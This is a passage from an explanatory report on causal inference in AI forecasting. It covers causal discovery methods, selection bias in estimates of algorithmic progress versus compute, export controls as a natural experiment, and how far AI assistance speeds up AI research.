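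This works because neither compute nor luck follows the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If both did, the errors would be independent in each direction and could not show which way the cause runs. LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, applies the idea to many variables. Additive-noise methods allow the relationship to be curved. They assume that the effect is a curved function of the cause plus independent noise. Apart from some special cases, only the true direction fits this assumption, even with Gaussian noise.

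Both approaches normally require measuring all common causes, and additive-noise methods also depend on the scale of measurement. If noise multiplies a model's time horizon by a random factor, it is additive in the logarithm of the horizon but not in hours. An analyst who uses hours may find that neither causal direction fits, or that the wrong one fits better. This is a serious weakness for AI forecasts because capability has no natural scale.

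Another family of methods compares different environments, such as countries or periods. These methods apply Haavelmo's idea of autonomy, that the relation between an effect and its direct causes should stay the same when something changes the causes. Suppose that capability equals compute plus random noise with a variance of 1. The variance of compute is also 1 in one country, but it is 4 in another, where chip supplies are less regular. The slope for predicting capability from compute is 1 in both countries, while the slope for predicting compute from capability is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Only the slope for predicting capability from compute is stable, which indicates that compute causes capability.

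This test requires environments that differ without changing the equation for the effect itself. Comparing AI before and after reasoning models would violate this requirement, because the new training methods changed how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Two countries with different chip supplies may also differ in their data and researchers, so a relation with the right causal direction could change between them and fail the test.

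### Why the order of events can mislead

An effect can't come before its cause, but checking which variable moved first doesn't always settle the direction, because companies act on what they expect. A laboratory may buy chips before its models improve because it already expects them to, just as people pick up umbrellas before it rains. The expectation causes the purchase, but outsiders see only the purchase and the later improvement.

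The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a formal version of checking what moved first. It asks whether past values of one variable improve the prediction of another, beyond what the second variable's own past provides. With two years of history, the equation for capability is:

```
capability(t) = k + φ₁·capability(t−1) + φ₂·capability(t−2)
                  + θ₁·compute(t−1) + θ₂·compute(t−2) + e(t)
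```

If θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, compute does not "Granger-cause" capability. The analyst then swaps the variables and tests the other direction.

Suppose a laboratory learns from small experiments, a year before release, exactly how much its next model will improve. It buys chips in proportion to that improvement, but only to serve the customers the model will attract, not for training. Suppose also that one year's improvement does not help predict the next. An analyst who knows last year's capability can then use past compute to predict capability perfectly, but past capability does not help predict compute. From a Granger test, the analyst would conclude that compute causes capability and not the reverse. In fact, the expected improvement determined the purchase, and removing the chips would not have changed the model.

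Including the laboratory's expectations in the equation would solve the problem, but outsiders rarely have internal test results or forecasts. Public dates are also unreliable evidence of when events happened. A developer may have finished training a model months before the release date that an outsider records, and may have ordered the chips years before that.

Loops also make it harder to tell which way a cause runs. If capability raises revenue within a month and the revenue pays for more rented compute within three, yearly data show all of them rising in the same year, so the Granger test can't use their order. If the test does find effects in both directions, the explanation could be a loop or a hidden common cause. Breaking variables down by date turns a loop into a chain, as in the three-equation model, but only if the data are frequent enough to separate the steps. *A Constraint-Based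 Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) extends the PC algorithm's approach to data with loops and hidden variables, but still requires reliable independence tests.

Series that trend upwards can look causally related when they aren't. Lafond and his colleagues cite a simulation by the economist Peter Thompson in which costs depended only on time and on disturbances that persisted from one period to the next. Buyers responded to lower costs, and the usual regression wrongly found that experience affected costs. Analysts often remove a steady trend by using yearly changes instead of levels, but this also removes most of the evidence when compute has grown at nearly the same rate every year. The data also cover few years. With ten yearly observations, the equation above has eight usable rows for estimating five coefficients.

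Averin and colleagues cite a comparison of Granger tests with several other families of time-series methods, in which no family did best under all conditions. For AI, a Granger test is most useful as a prediction check. If past compute does not improve predictions of capability over a long and varied record, that is some evidence against a large direct effect, although offsetting changes elsewhere could hide one.

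### No sample size is guaranteed to be enough

More data would reduce many of these errors, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough. Robins, Scheines and colleagues proved this in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) for methods that rely on faithfulness when there may be hidden common causes or the time order is unknown.

Their main example has a hidden variable Z that affects both X and Y:

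```
X = a·Z + noise
Y = b·X + c·Z + noise
```

All three variables have a variance of 1, so the correlation between X and Y is b + a·c. If b is 0.72, a is 0.9 and c is −0.8, the correlation is exactly zero, although X has a large effect on Y. The faithfulness assumption rules out this cancellation, so an analyst who makes it and finds no correlation can conclude that X doesn't cause Y.

But faithfulness allows almost exact cancellation. If c is −0.79, the correlation is 0.009, and an analyst would need about 47,000 cases for an even chance of distinguishing it from zero. If c is −0.799, the analyst would need about 4.7 million. For any sample size, some combination of strengths satisfies faithfulness and still makes a strong cause appear to have no effect.

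A test is pointwise consistent if, for any particular causal structure and set of strengths, its chance of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if some sample size keeps the chance of error below a chosen limit for every structure and set of strengths at once. Methods based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent, but Robins and colleagues showed that none is uniformly consistent. A method can therefore converge on the right answer without anyone knowing how large a sample it needs. The same argument applies to any test or estimator, including Bayesian ones, and it shows that confidence intervals for the size of the effect cannot both be valid and shrink as data accumulate.

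A stronger assumption can solve this problem. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* replaces faithfulness with one that, roughly speaking, also excludes near-cancellation. Whether that is reasonable depends on the subject, and Robins and his co-authors describe the practical implications of their result as controversial. The assumption seems risky for AI laboratories, which have good reason to make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Randomising X avoids the problem altogether, because it sets a to zero. The correlation then depends only on b, and a larger sample reliably gives a better answer.

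### An attempt on AI data

Few researchers have tried causal discovery on AI systems themselves. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used public leaderboard data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks to investigate whether some capabilities of language models cause others. Their analysis produced a causal order from general problem solving through instruction following to mathematics.

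Most models on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, which large companies trained on general text and released for others to adapt. A strong base model raises scores on everything, so the choice of base model is a confounder. Jin and colleagues therefore compared models only with others built on the same base. The remaining differences come from fine-tuning, the further training that users apply. The researchers treat each fine-tuned model as the result of an intervention on hidden capabilities.

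Their method combines non-Gaussian noise with invariance. They found that three underlying factors account for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and assumed that each score is a fixed weighted sum of these factors. For each base model, they looked for three independent, non-Gaussian influences that could have produced the scores, then searched for one order of the factors that would fit all the base models. If the factors form a chain, one influence affects all three factors, another affects only the second and third, and the last affects only the third. The best fit was for models built on two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which scored 0.04 on a measure where zero is a perfect fit.

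The factors have no labels, so the researchers named them after the benchmarks they matched best. The first follows BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test, and the last is almost identical to the score on difficult mathematics problems. The middle one matches IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, but it also gives heavy weight to the mathematics score. The name "instruction following" therefore only partly fits, and some of the factor's link to mathematics may come from that overlap.

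To test the link, the researchers fine-tuned models on instruction-following examples:

| Base model | IFEval before and after | Mathematics before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B (not used to find the order) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

The evidence for the arrow from instruction following to mathematics looks weaker than Jin and colleagues suggest. They cite these results and the larger gains among the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models. In these results, mathematics improved only for the Qwen models. Taken at face value, the published weights imply gains of roughly 9 to 12 points for the first three models in the table, but the actual gains were 0, 5 and 3. The leaderboard's instruction-tuned models did improve more, but their makers may have trained them on mathematics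 as well, even though the researchers excluded models that specialised in it.

The inferred order also depends on which base models the analysis includes. The researchers left out Qwen2-7B, a fifth candidate, because the shared structure fitted better without it. When they added two smaller base models, the first factor no longer looked like general problem solving but like a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills, though the arrow from the second factor to the third remained. In another test, on school and college mathematics questions, the method put college mathematics before elementary mathematics, which the researchers call counterintuitive.

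Several of the assumptions are hard to check. The relationships must be linear, the benchmarks must reflect the hidden factors in the same way for every base model, and the base model must be the only important common cause. A skilled fine-tuner with a good mixed dataset would violate the last assumption by improving both instruction following and mathematics. The method also places the factors in a single order from the start. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes structures in which general reasoning and instruction following have no causal link but both affect mathematics.

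Training experiments could test the order. Researchers would take many copies of one base model and randomly assign each to extra training on general reasoning, non-mathematical instructions, mathematics, or unrelated text as a control, with equal compute for all. They would repeat this with base models that were not used to find the order. They would also need to grade mathematical answers regardless of format, because a model can score higher by learning to present its answers correctly without getting better at mathematics.

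If the order is right, reasoning training should improve instruction following and mathematics, instruction training should improve mathematics but not reasoning, and mathematics training should improve neither of the others. The effects of reasoning training may be the hardest to test. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on BIG-Bench Hard, performance on that benchmark improved only marginally, possibly because general ability depends mostly on the base model's training compute. Mathematics training often makes models forget other skills, so a fall in instruction following might be a side effect of the training method. A clear rise in instruction following after mathematics training would be more informative, because it would mean that the causal arrow runs the other way or that the two skills reinforce each other.

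## Separating the effect of compute from that of better software

Almost everyone agrees that compute and better software both make AI systems more capable, but they disagree about how much each contributes, and therefore about how much a shortage of chips would slow AI. Most estimates come from records of past models, and they are right only if the laboratories with unusually good methods didn't also choose unusually large or small training runs.

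### The standard estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss on standard collections of text. Loss is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula for loss that DeepMind had fitted to its own training experiments:

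```
L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. To include better software, Ho and his co-authors assumed that each later year makes a dataset worth more, as if it had grown:

```
effective D = D · e^(g · (Y − Y₀))
```

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the growth rate of software efficiency for data. Parameters have their own similar rate. When the scaling law uses effective D, a regression gives a coefficient of β for the size of the dataset and β·g for the date, so dividing the second by the first gives g. For example, if β is 0.4 and the date coefficient is 0.2, g is 0.5, and a year of software progress has the same effect as making the dataset e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as large.

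Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the rates for parameters and data add up to a rate for compute. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year. Extending a slightly faster version of the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. In a separate breakdown, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

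Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their data don't directly show a 22,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained language models with that much compute. Larger scale and better methods also arrived together, so it is hard to separate their effects. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and versions in which α and β change over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the one they chose. The data therefore give little reason to prefer steady progress at every scale over methods that help more at large scale.

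### How laboratories' choices bias the estimate

The formula gives every laboratory the same software efficiency on a given date, so in 2025 a university's methods would be as good as Anthropic's. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) adds a term ε for how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the year's average. A laboratory can learn its own ε from small experiments before it decides how large a model to train. Outsiders can't observe ε, which is then a confounder because it affects both the scale of the training run and the loss.

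Whitfill simplifies the algebra by dropping N and E. In natural logarithms, and leaving out constants, the true relation and the fitted one are:

```
true:    ln L = − β · ln D − β · g · Y − β · ε
fitted:  ln L = − β̂ · ln D − β̂ · ĝ · Y
```

The hats mark estimates. Let d be the yearly growth of ln D, v the variance of ln D around that trend, and c the covariance between ln D and ε. For each unit by which ln D is above its trend, ε is on average c/v higher. The regression has no term for ε, so this part of its effect goes into the coefficient on data:

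```
β̂ = β · (1 + c/v)
```

The fitted line also has to match the average yearly fall in ln L, which is β · (g + d). So β̂ · (ĝ + d) must equal β · (g + d), and therefore:

```
ĝ + d = (g + d) / (1 + c/v)
```

As long as c is above −v, the estimate of software progress is too high when c is negative and too low when c is positive. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, where β is 0.4, g is 0.5 and d is 1.

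| Laboratories with better methods use | c/v | Fitted β | Fitted g | Yearly fall in ln L | Forecast fall if datasets stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets of average size | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Smaller datasets | −0.25 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Larger datasets | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

All three rows fit past progress equally well. A forecaster who wants to represent this uncertainty should therefore pair high values of β with low values of g, and vice versa. Drawing the two independently would include combinations that don't fit past progress.

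The sign of c is hard to guess. Companies with the largest datasets often have the best engineers too, which would make c positive. But suppose Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset. If Anthropic only wants to lead, it has no reason to pay for a larger dataset, and c would be negative.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study, with a true g of 0.45, or 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

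Whitfill also roughly estimates the real bias. Experiments that hold methods fixed estimate β at about 0.37, but the 2024 regression gives about 0.04. If selection explains the difference and the date coefficient is right, the regression overstates software progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and there are two reasons to doubt that selection explains so much of the gap.

The preferred regression leaves out E, the loss that no amount of data removes. Suppose loss is 2.2, of which E is 1.7 and more data can reduce the other 0.5. If the data exponent β is 0.37, ten times the data cuts the 0.5 to 0.21 and total loss to 1.91. Fitting that fall without E would give an exponent of only 0.06. Leaving out E also shrinks the date coefficient, so the ratio of the exponent to that coefficient may hardly change, and Ho and colleagues found that including E made no practical difference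 to their doubling times.

The equations above give the other reason to think the ninefold figure is a poor guide to the size of the bias. Whitfill's two simulated results fit those equations if datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year, so that d is about 0.95. The regression's estimate of g for data was about 0.9. If selection had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04, true g would be (0.9 + 0.95)/9.25 − 0.95, or about −0.75, which would mean software was rapidly getting worse. The objection itself is sound, though, and could easily change an estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

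### Samples that include only leading models

Analysts can also create the bias by selecting models for their capability. Suppose that a model's compute and hidden quality can each be one unit below average for the year, average, or one unit above. All nine combinations are equally common, and capability is the sum of the two. An analyst who studies only models with a sum of at least 1 keeps three combinations: high quality with average compute, average quality with high compute, and high quality with high compute. Among these models, quality is on average half a unit lower when compute is one unit higher, although the two are unrelated among all models.

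In the equations above, c/v is now −0.5. The fitted effect of scale is half the true effect, and software growth is estimated at 2.0 a year when it is actually 0.5. This is the same collider problem as with the list of notable models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues partly separated the two effects by estimating the effect of compute within a family of related models, such as Meta's LLaMA, whose members share most of their methods. They then measured how much of the frontier's yearly progress compute could not explain. The estimate depended on the reference family and on how they defined the frontier. With the first LLaMA family as the reference, software efficiency grew fivefold a year among the most capable models and eightfold among those with the best methods for their compute. With LLaMA 2 as the reference, it grew fourfold a year under both definitions.

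Another approach is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest training run that reaches it. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, shows that this can give badly wrong estimates when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. The rate is absurd because one company had more efficient methods than the other, and the calculation treats that difference as a month of progress.

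### Rerunning the old methods

Researchers can train models with old and new methods and set the compute themselves, so a laboratory's choice of scale can't confound the comparison. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

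They tested the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with and without the main refinements made since its introduction in 2017. Most saved less than half of the compute, and some saved almost none. They also compared it with its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so some partly duplicate each other.

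The experiments left out some known improvements, including better data and "mixture of experts" designs, in which only part of the model works on each token. Adding published estimates for these brings the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and Transformers up to about 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design. By contrast, the refinements made to the Transformer after 2017 helped about equally at every scale tested.

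A second change, in how to divide compute between parameters and data, also matters more in larger runs. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any extra compute for more parameters. In 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The older recipe wastes little compute in small runs but more and more as runs get larger.

The researchers extended both patterns to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction gives a 3.7-fold gain. Changes that help equally at every scale contribute another 2.6-fold, and multiplying the three gives a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on compute account for 88% of the total.

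The paper understates the remaining gap because it compares totals from periods of different lengths. It sets the reconstruction's factor of 3,360 against the regression's 22,000 and finds a factor of 6.5 unexplained, but the first covers eleven years and the second only about nine and a half. Over eleven years, the regression's trend would give about 93,000, leaving a factor of nearly 30 unexplained. The yearly rates, which are easier to compare, are 2.1-fold for the reconstruction and 2.8-fold for the regression.

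A bigger weakness is that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching 2023 scale means extending a trend line over about five orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that the Transformer's advantage is 20-fold at 10¹⁷ operations and grows as compute to the power 0.25. At 10²² operations it is 356-fold. If the exponent is a quarter smaller or larger, the advantage is 173-fold or 730-fold. The researchers tried changes of this size, and the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. But that check assumes the trend line stays straight, and no large-scale LSTM experiment confirms this.

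The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings might close some of the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed OpenAI's recipe, which is uncertain for many models. In February 2026 Epoch AI reported a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from this research when extended to 10²³ operations. The paper's current estimate of 3,360-fold is for a smaller run, but the difference in scale seems too small to explain the whole change, so the total is probably sensitive to the details of the analysis.

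Larger experiments would help, and a large AI laboratory could easily afford them. A modern AI chip running at 40% of its top speed takes about 7,000 hours to perform 10²² operations, which costs around $14,000 at $2 an hour. The total would be higher because LSTMs use such chips less efficiently and a proper comparison would need dozens of runs. Gundlach told Epoch AI's reviewer that his team had been short of compute.

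### Compute as a cause of measured software efficiency

If these results are roughly right, the usual diagram lacks an arrow. In the AI Futures Model, for example, training compute and software efficiency are separate causes of effective compute. The experiments suggest that training compute also affects software efficiency as researchers measure it:

```
experiment compute, researchers → methods
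methods, training compute → measured software efficiency
training compute, measured software efficiency → capability
```

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, explains the new arrow with a thought experiment. Suppose the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Everyone switches to Transformers in 2018, then trains ever larger ones without improving the methods. An analyst who compares each new model with an LSTM would still record a further tenfold gain in software efficiency by 2025, or about 39% a year.

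The rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The software efficiency of this series grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers describes what today's developers gain from newer methods.

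The 63% annual gain in software efficiency comes from a period when the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the gain is a power of compute, the exponent is about 0.35, so ten times the compute raises measured software efficiency about 2.2-fold. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, this gain would fall to about 27% a year, even if researchers were as inventive as before. A model with separate trends for compute and software would not predict this slowdown.

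The first line of the diagram shows a different route, in which compute leads to new methods through experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting compute may therefore slow the discovery of new methods. A cap on single training runs would mostly affect the value of existing methods at scale, while a shortage of all chips would also reduce the number of new methods.

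The new arrow can't account for gains made while compute is nearly flat. According to Epoch AI, capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains more of that improvement than scale does.

### Whether developer effects remove the bias

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for differences between laboratories. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects:

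```
ln( y / (1 − y) ) = constant + b · log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder
```

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, the left side is the log-odds of that score, and C is training compute. The period and developer terms are fixed effects, which means that the period term is the same for every model released in the same one of three periods, and the developer term is the same for every model from one company or group of smaller developers. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and the period term was 0.69 higher in the latest period than in the earliest. The shared progress between those periods therefore raised scores as much as a 10^(0.69/0.79)-fold increase in compute, which is about 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

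The researchers attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best model of the latest period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with about 5,000 times as much compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remaining −1.3 comes from the individual models, because GPT-4.5 scored low for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

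These fixed effects answer part of Whitfill's objection. If Anthropic's methods are always better than xAI's by the same amount, the developer terms absorb the difference, so it doesn't bias the estimated effect of compute. But a company's methods also vary from one model to the next, and it may choose each model's scale after seeing small tests of the methods it plans to use. If it does, the estimate can still be biased. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency within companies, with a model at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

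Fixed effects can make the bias worse. Suppose that companies with better methods use more compute, but that each company uses less compute for its better-designed models. With invented numbers, differences between companies contribute 0.8 to the variance v and 0.1 to the covariance c, while differences within companies contribute 0.2 and −0.1. Across all models, c is then zero, and an ordinary regression gives the right answer. Adding developer terms removes the differences between companies, so c/v becomes −0.1/0.2, or −0.5, and the estimated effect of compute is half what it should be.

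The result also depends on which models are in the regression. The researchers split 122 models from major developers into halves by compute. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the lower half but by only 0.47 in the upper half. Repeating their calculation with the coefficients for each half gives shared progress of 1.7-fold over the whole period (about 1.4-fold a year) for small models and 51-fold (about 11-fold a year) for large ones. With the coefficient for large models, compute explains only 1.7 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Each half has just 61 models, and errors in estimated compute matter more when compute varies less. Even so, the finding that compute explains the entire improvement at the frontier depends on the same slope fitting all models, from small fine-tuned ones to GPT-4.5.

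The 809 models also provide fewer than 809 independent observations, because 770 of them descend from 211 base models. And the developer terms reflect more than better methods. Microsoft's models appear to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, but its Phi series was trained partly on text written by larger models, and the data don't include the compute used for those larger models.

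Mertens and his co-authors left out reasoning models because nobody publishes how much compute these models use while answering. When they added ten, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, so the 80% to 90% estimate describes an earlier way of building frontier models.

### Current estimates of software progress

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI collected estimates of software progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though he warns that this guess might change from day to day. The review includes a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, who tracked the smallest models at given levels of capability, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table gives the main figures as the yearly fall in the compute needed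 for a given result.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Not given as a yearly rate | Small experiments, extended to large scale |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 | Regression of loss on scale and date |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | Statistical model |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | 1.4 to 11, by size of model | Regression with developer effects |
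| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | Effect of compute within model families |
| Scher | 16 | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 | Smallest models at a given capability |
| Epoch AI's reviewer | 10 | 2 to 50 | Judgement, including post-training |

When analysts recalculated the 2024 estimate with updated data, its interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Some later work still uses the original 8.4-month halving time, including *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which counts it among the estimates that set its baseline. *The Closing Window* (2026) instead cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year and warns that fast progress could make limits on training compute unworkable.

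Anson Ho thinks it unlikely to be a coincidence that several approaches give growth of several-fold a year. Their agreement is some evidence, but most of the approaches use the same kind of records and assume that methods help equally at every scale, so they could share an error. The forum post on algorithmic progress also warns that similar numbers can measure different things. For example, a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed quality may come mostly from small models that learned from large ones, and it is weak evidence of how much compute the large ones needed.

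Progress looks slower at a fixed, small scale. The 76-fold total from the MIT experiments and published estimates works out to about 1.5-fold a year over eleven years. Nanochat, the small open-source model discussed in the forum post, came seven years after GPT-2 and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at a six-hundredth of the training cost. The post's author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, which leaves 100-fold for software and data, or 1.9-fold a year. Neither figure includes the training that produces reasoning models, which may account for much of the recent progress at the frontier. But both are closer to what a forecaster needs to predict progress once compute stops growing, and both are well below tenfold a year.

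In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. In an earlier note, Whitfill also suggests looking for an outside event that changed laboratories' compute but not the quality of their methods.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

Economists call such an event an instrument. It must affect the cause, and it must not affect the outcome by any other route or share a common cause with the outcome. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses one to study a related question, whether AI companies buy more compute per researcher when researchers become expensive relative to chips. If researchers become more productive, they could both earn more and use more compute, which would confound the comparison. The paper therefore uses local wages for skilled workers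 as the instrument, because they affect what a company pays whether or not its own researchers have become more productive. This fails if high-wage areas also attract researchers who use more compute for other reasons.

American limits on chip sales to China look like a possible instrument for compute. The United States introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024 to reduce Chinese developers' access to compute. There is now a large gap in compute between American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined.

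An analyst would estimate the elasticity of capability with respect to compute by dividing the capability that Chinese laboratories lost because of the controls by the compute they lost, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the controls cut their compute to a tenth of what it would have been, a drop of 1 on a base-10 scale, and that with methods unchanged this lowers their time horizon by 0.4. The estimate is then 0.4, which is the correct elasticity for training compute alone. But if the shortage also leads the laboratories to put more effort into software, and this wins back 0.15, the estimate falls to 0.25. If instead they run fewer experiments and lose another 0.15, it rises to 0.55. A government can use whichever figure it observes to judge the total effect of its controls, but a forecaster can't use it to isolate the effect of training compute, because it may include these changes in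 software.

Commentators disagree about which of these side effects is larger. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to innovate and may have sped up China's progress. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that American companies constantly improve efficiency too, so the controls need not have caused the Chinese gains. A longer extract in The Wire China adds that scarcity also limits experiments, and that if scarcity produced better methods, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. None of these arguments measures either effect, and both could be real.

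The timing is also unclear. According to The Wire China's extract, DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the restrictions. It later trained its V3 model on the H800. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia had designed this chip, a weakened version of a leading one, to comply with the 2022 rules. So the first controls changed the kind of chip DeepSeek could buy, and the loss of compute came gradually. Allen also noted that the often-quoted cost of V3, under $6 million, covers only the final pretraining run and not the hundreds of experiments before it. Using that figure to estimate DeepSeek's compute would greatly overstate the efficiency of its methods.

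ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first US export controls on AI chips and set off a worldwide rush of investment in language models, so any change in Chinese AI since late 2022 could be a response to either event. American laboratories are also a poor comparison group, because Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models and copy published methods. If American progress helps Chinese laboratories catch up, the gap between Chinese and American laboratories understates how much the loss of compute slowed Chinese progress.

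*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls gave Chinese owners of AI supercomputers more reason for secrecy, especially any who used smuggled chips. Its database consistently covered 10% to 20% of China's estimated AI computing power, so greater secrecy doesn't seem to have reduced its coverage much. But because the database is missing most of that computing power, an analyst would have to guess how much compute each laboratory lost to the controls.

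A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on such guesses. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese laboratories have a tenth of the compute and equally good methods, this lag implies that effective compute grows tenfold in seven months, or about 52-fold a year. If frontier compute grows 4.1-fold a year, software efficiency must then grow about 13-fold a year. If Chinese methods are instead twice as efficient, perhaps because American models supply some of the training data, the same lag implies software growth of only about fourfold a year.

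A few researchers have studied the effects of the controls statistically. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared the finances of firms under the controls with those of other firms, before and after the controls took effect. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, presented at a conference in April 2026, is more relevant here. It reports that gains in AI benchmark performance followed successive phases of the restrictions, and proposes tests of how developers adapted. Benchmark scores were rising almost everywhere in those years, so gains after a restriction aren't evidence that the restriction caused them. No published study appears to have used the controls to separate the effect of compute from that of software.

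A comparison within China might work better. Laboratories that had large stocks of chips when the export controls began in October 2022 lost less compute at first than those that didn't, while all of them had the same government, domestic market and access to American research. However, a company that bought 10,000 advanced chips before ChatGPT existed probably also had unusually good researchers or unusual confidence in its methods, and either would help its models regardless of the controls.

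## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Most records of software progress come from years when people did nearly all the research. At Anthropic, Claude models now write much of the code. If this speeds up research enough, steady growth can start to accelerate.

### From a better model to faster progress

The feedback loop has four links: more capable AI helps more with research tasks, this help adds to research labour, labour and experiment compute produce better software, and better software makes AI more capable.

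Speeding up one research task speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. Suppose AI makes researchers five times as fast at writing code, which used to fill half their day, and helps with nothing else. A day's work now takes 0.5/5 + 0.5 = 0.6 of a day, so they are 1.67 times as fast overall. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models research output as labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, output rises by a factor of 1.67^0.55, or 1.32. In Kwa's forecasting model, about two thirds of the growth in effective compute comes from software and the rest from chips, which coding help doesn't affect. Effective compute therefore grows about 1.2 times as fast.

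### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

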